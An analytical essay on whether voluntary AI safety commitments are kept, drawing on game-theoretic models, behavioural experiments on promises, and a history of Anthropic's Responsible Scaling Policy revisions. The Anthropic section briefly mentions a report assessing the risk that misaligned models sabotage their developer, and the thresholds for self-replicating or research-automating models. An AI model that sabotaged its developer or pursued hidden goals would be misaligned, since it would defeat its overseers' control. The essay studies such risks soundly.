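The timing of rewards also affects whether a promise holds. Ray, in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a series of agreements between one party that can commit to the current deal and one that can renege on it. The efficient series always reaches, after a finite time, the terms best for the party that can renege, which gives that party a reason to keep the agreement until then. Voluntary safety policies usually put the rewards at the start instead.

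### Escape clauses that carry a price

Thomas and Worrall's wage rule suggests that adjusting an agreement is better than losing it. A developer with a limit of 18 will renege entirely on an obligation that costs 30, but might keep one reduced to 18. In their model, however, the firm and the worker can both see the market wage. If only the developer knows its costs, it could claim that every obligation exceeds its limit.

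One answer to this is to charge for using the exception. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model countries that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will press for protection in future. An escape clause lets a country break its obligations temporarily when the pressure is unexpectedly high, at a cost agreed in advance. Agreements with such clauses last longer. They are also easier to reach, because states know they are not fixing the division of the gains permanently.

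The price has to fall within a certain range. Suppose complying usually costs a party 10 but occasionally costs 40, and the limit stays at 18.

| Price of escape | When complying costs 10 | When complying costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None available | Complies | Reneges, and cooperation ends |
| 5 | Pays to escape | Pays to escape |
| 15 | Complies | Pays to escape, and cooperation continues |
| 25 | Complies | Reneges, and cooperation ends |

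If the penalty is 5, the party can treat the obligation as a small fee. If it is 25, the party would rather leave the agreement than pay, so the clause has no practical effect. With a penalty between 10 and 18, the party performs in ordinary times and stays in the agreement in bad ones.

Putting a price on escape also makes it matter less that outsiders can't see the pressure a party is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider the case where each government has private information about that pressure when it must perform. If escape were free, a government could always plead hardship, but if escape costs 15, a government that would lose only 10 by performing has no reason to.

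The admissions required by METR's 2023 escape clause were a penalty of this sort. Karnofsky later objected, in effect, that this penalty would often be close to zero. His objection supports choosing a different penalty, perhaps a payment or a period of outside supervision, as much as it supports rejecting the clause.

The analogy with trade is also weaker because a country can lower a tariff the year after raising it, while a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. Temporary escape is therefore possible from some obligations, such as a limit on the pace of training, but not from others.

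### Why a good record may mean little

States keep most of their international obligations with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that this is often because states choose what to sign, and write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They therefore reject the conclusion some researchers had drawn from high compliance, that treaties work well without much enforcement.

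They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In the repeated game, a shallow obligation has a small C. If δ is 0.5 and drafters know it, they will write obligations with a C of 1 and avoid any with a C of 30. Every party will then comply, and an observer who looked only at the record might conclude that an obligation with a C of 30 would hold too. That obligation would fail at once unless somebody also added enforcement.

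This matters especially for conditional obligations, which are all shallow until their triggers fire. A developer's record becomes informative only when the obligation requires something the developer would rather not do. It is therefore useful to compare the developer's conduct with what it would have done without the promise. That is hard to establish, but a delayed release or an abandoned product is better evidence that the promise changed its conduct than a completed form is.

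Downs and colleagues' argument implies that nobody should cite a developer's record on shallow obligations as a reason to trust it with a demanding one. Shallow obligations can still be useful, since regular tests may take little effort yet give the first warning of danger.

### Punishing only those who promised

The general theory does not specify who does the punishing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds sanctions to a model of an AI race between two developers. Each can work safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which is s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they tie. With probability p, a disaster causes an unsafe winner to lose everything.

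Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. The pair therefore does better by being unsafe when (1 − p)s is greater than 1, which for s = 1.5 means p is below one third. When p is above about 0.78, developers end up working safely of their own accord. Between these two values, both would be better off safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads because a developer that cuts corners beats one that does not.

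Han and colleagues then let each developer offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment holds only if both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. The other developer loses some of its own speed if it does the punishing. A developer that declines to commit can work unsafely without a penalty.

A simulation of 100 players, who tend to copy whoever is doing better, shows which behaviour lasts. At low risk, players who openly decline to commit take over. In the lower part of the middle range, the winners are players who commit, work safely with others who commit, and punish cheats. At higher risk, players work safely without committing. Punishing all unsafe work, by contrast, suppresses it even where it would have benefited both developers.

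The voluntary scheme works in the middle range because committed players work unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage over them. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some players who promise safety and never deliver it survive.

This supports a scheme in which signing is optional and breaking one's word is heavily punished, but the model differs greatly from a conditional safety obligation. Its commitments have no trigger, and players who cheat do so from the start rather than signing sincerely and changing their minds when they have to comply. The punisher also always knows who cheated. The model counts only the two developers' benefit as "collective", which is why a one in four chance of disaster can count as low risk. If the disaster harmed bystanders, society would want safety in a much wider range of cases,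 and the freedom to decline would be much harder to defend.

### When two firms can sustain a pause

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no outside punisher. Its two firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. Each firm can move at any speed from zero to one, and safety research advances at a fixed speed q between those limits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, is zero until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and it does not fall as that gap widens.

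A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α greater than β. "Pacing" means keeping capability exactly level with safety, and "racing" means increasing it at full speed. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give a race starting level with safety the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

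| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1−q)(α−β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie is not |
| Between (1−q)(α−β) and (1−q)α | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1−q)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

The factor 1−q is how much faster a racing firm goes than a pacing one. When both race, each gains α from its own extra progress and loses β from its rival's, so the lower cutoff is the point at which the hazard cancels their joint gain. Below it, both firms prefer the race. The upper cutoff leaves out β. Above it, a firm gains by spending time on the safety line even if it expects its rival to race regardless, because the risk it avoids outweighs the lead it gives up.

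With α = 2, β = 1 and q = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which both firms would be better off pacing. A leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

They also ask when the threat of a race can sustain a pause. In the strategy they consider, each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has departed from pacing. Provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing can last forever if and only if each firm prefers permanent pacing to mutual racing at every capability level it will pass through. This is the repeated-game condition again, with the race as the punishment. The threat is credible because each firm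 would want to race if the other did.

How much secrecy weakens the threat depends on the lag between building a model and deploying it. With q = 0.5, six months of hidden racing give a firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. If the hazard is intermediate and always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing fails once the lag exceeds a certain maximum. If the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator inside the company.

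Pacing also has to start in time. Two tied firms stop and wait for safety to catch up if they are only a little ahead of it, but keep racing if they are too far ahead, even when they would have paced from an earlier starting point. Waiting would take too long, and their existing models would stay dangerous throughout. If a trigger fires late, both firms may therefore already be too far ahead to want to stop.

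Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. The firms can't speed up safety research, because the model fixes its rate, q, from outside and gives them no safety budget. They also care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would pace more readily. The model doesn't include a third firm, or one that estimates the hazard to be much lower than the others do, either of which could make pacing harder to sustain.

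### When a pause must begin and how long it can last

Even a developer that wants to keep its promise may be unable to. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late, since a rival would catch up by then. The lab in the model always follows the regulator's rule, but nobody knows how much protection safety research will produce.

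Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Each unit of safety knowledge divides the hazard by e, so the lab needs ln 57, or about 4.05 units. If it put all its computing power into safety, it could produce about 0.236 units a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months.

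The two promises together allow 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as assumed in the scenario, the lab cannot keep both promises even by spending all 30 months on safety. Above 69 percent, it can keep both by spending the first year entirely on safety, then repeating its original path of development while putting its spare computing power into more safety research. At exactly 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' services. Gan leaves open whether the lab can keep both promises between 57 and 69 percent.

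A short pause reduces total risk if the knowledge gained, multiplied by all the hazard ahead, exceeds the danger of staying with the current model. In the basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. A 12-month pause then, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Delaying the pause becomes worthwhile if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons lose their relevance. If research productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start is a little after month 9.

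Keeping under a monthly ceiling is a stricter requirement than lowering the total risk. Gan's theorem gives three tests for a pause:

- the hazard must not have gone over the ceiling before the pause begins;
- the model the lab already has must be under the ceiling while the lab stands still;
- the pause must last long enough to protect every later model, and no longer than the lead over the rival.

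With the tripling and fading just described, and a ceiling of 0.15 a month (about three times the scenario's own), a 12-month pause passes only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces knowledge that is too weak and fades too much, and a later one begins after the breach. The window lasts about ten weeks, and a developer could easily spend that long arguing over whether its trigger had fired. At the scenario's own ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind passes, whenever it begins.

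These dates come from assumed numbers and should not guide a real policy. The model also assumes that an assessor can measure the hazard, which is the hardest part in practice, and it replaces the rival with a fixed deadline. The more robust result is that a ceiling and a deadline can conflict, and the regulator has to promise both before it knows whether they do.

This is also relevant to C. A rule that slows the lab just enough to stay under Gan's ceiling delays it by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Suppose the longest delay a developer would accept in the repeated game is 18 months. It would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the other two, and it could not have known which case it was in when it signed.

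## Experiments on promises, pledges and backing down

In most of the models so far, a party keeps its word only when it benefits from doing so. Experimenters can test this by giving people real money and a chance to renege. Most participants are students playing for a few dollars or euros, so the results are not a sound basis for estimating how often an AI company or a state would break its word. They are more useful for finding out what makes reneging more or less common.

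### Deciding before and after the condition arises

A party that accepts a conditional obligation decides in advance what it will do if a particular event happens. Experimental economists often ask participants to do the same. In the strategy method, each player states a choice for every situation that might arise, and the experimenter carries out the one that applies. In the direct-response method, players choose after seeing what has happened. Brandts and Charness (2011) collected 29 comparisons of the two methods in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results.

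A comparison by Büchner and colleagues resembles a small windfall clause. Each of three players had a two-thirds chance of winning a fixed sum. Some decided beforehand how much they would give to the losers if they won, while others decided once they knew they had won. Both groups gave similar amounts, so knowing they had won did not in itself make people less generous.

Other experimenters let participants change their minds. Fong and colleagues asked 80 people to plan how much they would return to a partner in each of three cases, then let them revise the plan, for a small fee, after learning what the partner had done. Only 12 revised it, and half of those became more generous. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked 63 people whether they would insure each of seven sums of money they might receive. Only two changed their choice after learning which sum they had, although Brandts and Charness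 note that people may simply dislike changing their minds.

These results suggest that people can predict fairly well what they will want to do in a simple situation with small stakes. But the condition in these games was quite likely to arise, and players knew from the start what they would lose by acting on the plan. Neither is true for a developer that accepts a safety obligation because it thinks the trigger is far-fetched.

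Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had people play eight versions of a game in which the second player can either repay the first player's cooperation or exploit it. They varied how much the second player gained by exploiting it and how much the first player then lost. Few second players repaid cooperation in all eight versions, and most changed their strategy as the amounts changed. A person's sincere plan to cooperate when they would gain little by exploiting the other player is therefore a poor guide to what they will do when they would gain more.

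The clearest difference in the survey was in punishment. In all five studies that allowed a comparison, players punished others less when they had to decide in advance. Brosig and colleagues found that 42 percent of players who had just seen a partner act selfishly paid a small amount to punish that partner, while none of those deciding in advance chose to. If employees and customers behave the same way, they may punish a developer more severely for breaking its word than they would have predicted, so R, the developer's loss from reneging, would be higher than it looks.

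There is also evidence against this. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, found that people were about as likely to punish an unfair offer by rejecting it under either method. Offerman and colleagues recommended to some players a strategy under which one defection ends cooperation for good. In 8 of 30 cases, the player's actual choice differed from the strategy they had submitted, usually because they cooperated when it called for punishment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain a pause by threatening to race forever if anyone breaks it, but real parties may find such a severe threat hard to believe.

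### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether a promise that nobody can enforce changes what people do. They ran the experiment with 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The first player could take a safe $5 for each of them or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second player had kept the $14 or had rolled the die and been unlucky.

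When second players could send a message beforehand, the share who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 percent. In a version where the safe option was $7 each, it rose from 25 to 49 percent. Among second players who promised something in their message, 79 percent rolled, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to cooperate may have been more willing to promise. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out players trying to look good to the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

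Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others, and a promise raises others' expectations. Another possibility is that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated these explanations in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs exchanged short messages before either person knew which of them would make the decision, so a promise to roll was conditional and applied only if the computer picked the person who had made it. The decider then faced the same choice as before, with euros instead of dollars.

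After the messages, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. Only the deciders knew about the switch, and they could read their new partner's earlier conversation. A partner whose previous decider had promised a roll therefore still expected one.

Deciders who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73 percent of the time. The rate was 54 percent for those who had made a promise but then met a new partner to whom someone else had promised a roll, hardly more than the 52 percent for those whose new partner had received no promise. Deciders thought their partners' expectations were about equally high in the first two cases, so guilt about disappointing people cannot explain the difference.

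Chance decided who got a new partner, so the gap of 19 percentage points is a better estimate of what a promise adds than comparing people who chose to promise with people who did not. It is close to the gain that Charness and Dufwenberg found from allowing messages. Roughly half of Vanberg's deciders would have rolled anyway, about a fifth rolled because they had promised this particular person, and just over a quarter broke their promise. Crediting the promise with all 73 percent would be the mistake that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about in treaties.

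Keeping the promise cost €4 out of €14, and a partner was never told what the decider had chosen, so R was close to zero. Promises still had an effect, so the simple compliance condition leaves out a real motive. That motive may be weaker in a company. Vanberg's deciders largely ignored promises they had not made themselves, and a new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's safety policy is a little like a decider who meets someone else's promisee, although the executive acts for the same company that made the promise and may feel bound by that. But executives usually share such decisions with a board, and each person may feel less responsible than the students, who decided alone.

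The form of a promise may also matter. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a bare promise that players could either send or withhold. People then behaved much as they did when they could send no message. This is slightly worrying for commitments such as those made in Seoul, where sixteen companies accepted the same prepared text.

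Charness and Dufwenberg also concluded that their new results mainly supported guilt about disappointing others as the reason people keep promises, so the disagreement with Vanberg remains open. If that explanation is right, a developer that keeps reminding people that its policy may change will feel less bound by it. Those reminders will matter less if people keep promises because they gave their word, but a change of leadership could then matter more.

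### Pledges against a shared disaster

AI developers make promises about a danger that threatens many people, and what each developer achieves depends on the others. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on this kind of problem with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The experiment never mentioned the climate to the players.

The students played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

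Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew that the loss was exactly €15 or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What players knew | Average pledge (chips) | Average contribution (chips) | Players who gave less than they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
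|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 14.4 | 15.6 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 15.8 | 7.7 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 8.0 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. When players did not know the threshold, they pledged slightly more but gave only about half of what they had pledged.

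The incentives explain much of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips in total. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, and each player also receives €0.05 from the chip. A chip that costs €1 therefore returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer. Each player wants the others to buy more, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that players in these groups used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to do so.

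The AI equivalent of this threshold is the level of capability at which a catastrophe becomes likely, which may be far from the number in a developer's safety framework. Making that number more exact will not change the developer's incentives unless the developer believes that the danger begins close to it. Even a group that knows the threshold is vulnerable to a single defector. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one person had given far less than they pledged.

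Pledges become reliable only when the threshold is known very precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with narrower threshold ranges. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), no group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160 or wider, but 40 percent of groups did when it was 145 to 155.

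These students played only once, so they could not watch one another and respond as companies and states can. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six who saw everyone's contributions after each round. Each player started with $40, and if the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, while groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance. In the single-round game the corresponding chance was close to zero, so repeated interaction may help, although the games differ in other ways too.

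Some groups facing an uncertain threshold received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no significant effect. Groups whose warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132 contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 without a warning, and had a 61 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The rise in contributions was statistically significant, but the improvement in the chance of avoiding the loss was not. Only two of these ten groups contributed the $22 a person that would have made them completely safe.

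The gap between pledges and contributions was widest when players knew least about the threshold. More precise tests of dangerous capabilities might therefore make developers' promises more reliable, especially if the results arrive while there is still time to act. In one respect, the games probably make promises look more reliable than they would be in AI, because no player could get ahead of the others by giving less. A developer that quietly does less than it promised saves money and also gains ground on its rivals.

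### Penalties people chose for themselves

One way to make a promise more reliable is to attach a penalty to it. John (2016), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested this with 913 people, most of them on low incomes, who lived near two branches of a rural bank in the Philippines. A random half were offered a savings account with fixed regular instalments. They chose their own savings goal and a penalty that would go to charity if they fell too far behind. The penalty had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the goal.

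Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account took it, and 55 percent of these clients defaulted. The defaulters paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Eighty percent of all clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed their plan. John argues that random misfortunes would have spread the defaults more evenly, and suggests that many clients knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much, so they chose penalties too small to keep them going. Consistent with this, people who better understood their own impatience were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they did. John also found some evidence that clients were too optimistic about their income or had disagreed about money at home.

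The account still worked well on average. By their goal dates, people in the control group had saved 27 pesos at the bank, and those offered the account had saved 429 pesos more, even after penalties and though most had turned it down. John cites a similar result from Giné and colleagues, who offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share who quit by three percentage points, although 66 percent of those who signed up failed the test. A commitment can therefore do some good even when many people default on it, though those who default may bear most of the harm.

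An AI developer that writes its own safety policy also chooses how much it will lose by breaking it. The savers had made promises to themselves and were worse off when they defaulted, but a developer that breaks a safety promise may come out ahead while others bear the risk, so it may deliberately choose a weak penalty. A regulator that lets companies choose their own penalties above a minimum should probably set that minimum high enough to work, because most companies are likely to choose it.

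### The political price of backing down

Voters usually choose the penalties that political leaders face. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat abroad and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. Respondents penalized leaders who backed down under a wide range of conditions, and the penalty was larger the further the leaders had escalated. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a later experiment on the same subject, describes the research as consistently finding that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who damage their country's reputation for resolve.

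If the same pattern holds for companies, a developer will suffer more for dropping a commitment it promoted heavily to recruits and legislators than for dropping one it left in a policy document. This would give outsiders a reason to welcome such promotion, even when it looks like marketing.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare public disapproval of backing down with disapproval of going to war. A leader who expects a war to be even less popular will still back down, so the threat may not be credible. Trager and Vavreck therefore used two large survey experiments to measure approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. The compliance condition calls for the same comparison, because R matters only in relation to C, the cost of complying. For an AI company, this would mean measuring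 how people react when it breaks a pause commitment and how customers and investors react when it keeps one.

A company's audience is also different from a president's. Voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them, but most customers have probably never heard of a developer's safety policy, and many would be pleased to get the model the policy was supposed to hold back. Investors may be too. Employees and regulators are more likely to object, and both can cause problems for the company.

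Finally, audiences have less reason to punish a company for backing down if they accept its explanation. Developers that revise their safety policies often cite new information. Outsiders who cannot see the company's test results will find it hard to tell whether such an explanation is true, so a false one may protect the company almost as well as a true one.

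## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic became the first company with a frontier safety framework when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, and it had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Readers of its explanations for these changes have been unusually well informed, partly because the company keeps a public changelog and several employees have argued openly with critics about what the policy promised.

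### The promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had hoped to define these levels once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique of what happened to it. The policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's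 example, in which a clearly bad actor is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent and AI would help to prevent it.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rival's conduct had to pose a serious risk to the world, but the rival no longer had to be malicious. If Anthropic used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. These terms resemble those METR had proposed a year earlier. Anthropic could still invoke the clause only in response to a less careful rival.

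### How the rules changed after the first year

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the first version.

| Subject | What Anthropic had done | What it then changed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months | Finished its latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Tests of autonomy | Replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether this needed an update |
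| Drawing out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Ran tests in one domain that were not designed to establish it | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and outsiders would probably not have learned of most of them without its report. Its reasons for the changes are also plausible. For example, it found that a three-month cycle pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. But it also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and it loosened the interval and the buffer to match what it had managed to do. These were small matters, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat a large one.

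Version 2.0 was looser in some ways and stricter in others. Under the first version, a model able to replicate itself and operate independently would have triggered the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it originally had in mind, did not require ASL-3 and would instead prompt further testing. But Anthropic could no longer clear a model just by running a fixed list of tests, and now had to make the case that the model was far enough from each threshold.

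### The thresholds for automating AI research

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. Anthropic has rewritten this part of the policy more often than any other.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic would do once a model crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), AI R&D-4 | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models |
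| 2.1 (March 2025), AI R&D-5 | The model could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | Apply higher safeguards, never fully defined |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its published safety goals and report on the risk |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | As in version 3.0 |

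The affirmative case was the duty closest to being triggered. It would have required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic practised for this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company also committed to writing a similar report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

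On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the promised sabotage report the same day. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept a single threshold, which matched Anthropic's existing interpretation of the much higher AI R&D-5. The new version reduced the affirmative case to a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at that higher threshold.

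Anthropic went on publishing risk assessments, so readers did not immediately lose much information, but they did lose a standard. An affirmative case fails if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable, whereas a risk assessment can be complete whatever level of risk it reports.

In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic explained that the surviving threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, not in the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July edition, version 3.4, gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

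Version 3.4 also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable account of the danger Anthropic has in mind, but it makes the test demanding, and a model could do nearly all of a company's research before meeting it.

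### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The company aspires to the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

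For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025. It moved most of the stronger measures to the industry's side, including security at roughly the level the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less to weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

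Press coverage focused on the general promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped, but an appendix still commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
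- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own overall precautions are at least as good.

The lead commitment covers the case in which a pause by one developer does the most good, at least in Gan's model. But the trigger now depends on Anthropic's knowledge of its rivals as well as on its own models, and the company warns that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic can truthfully say that the evidence is unclear in most of the circumstances likely to arise.

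Version 3.0 also made a looser form of METR's escape clause part of ordinary procedure. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's systems pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the expected behavior of competitors is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, must approve it.

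In version 3.1, the company stated explicitly that it was still free to pause when the policy did not require it, and by version 3.4 it promised to "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. It used that freedom when it delayed its next model in late 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that its tests had been much less decisive than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which puts them in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it was too uncertain about the risk to make a case that would persuade other companies and governments to act.

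Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. It had thought the world would see the danger and coordinate when the thresholds were reached, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky notes that the RSP appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, a few months after leading scientists began to warn the public and shortly before Britain's first AI safety summit.

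The last reason was that no company could reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, a still stricter security standard, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way it could easily meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The ambiguity of the tests seems to have surprised both Anthropic and METR after Anthropic made its promise in 2023. The political disappointment was also partly a surprise, though Karnofsky calls it "not a very recent update". Anthropic did expect the higher safeguards to be difficult. It writes that it recognised from the start that some would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve unilaterally, and that it hoped governments would step in in time.

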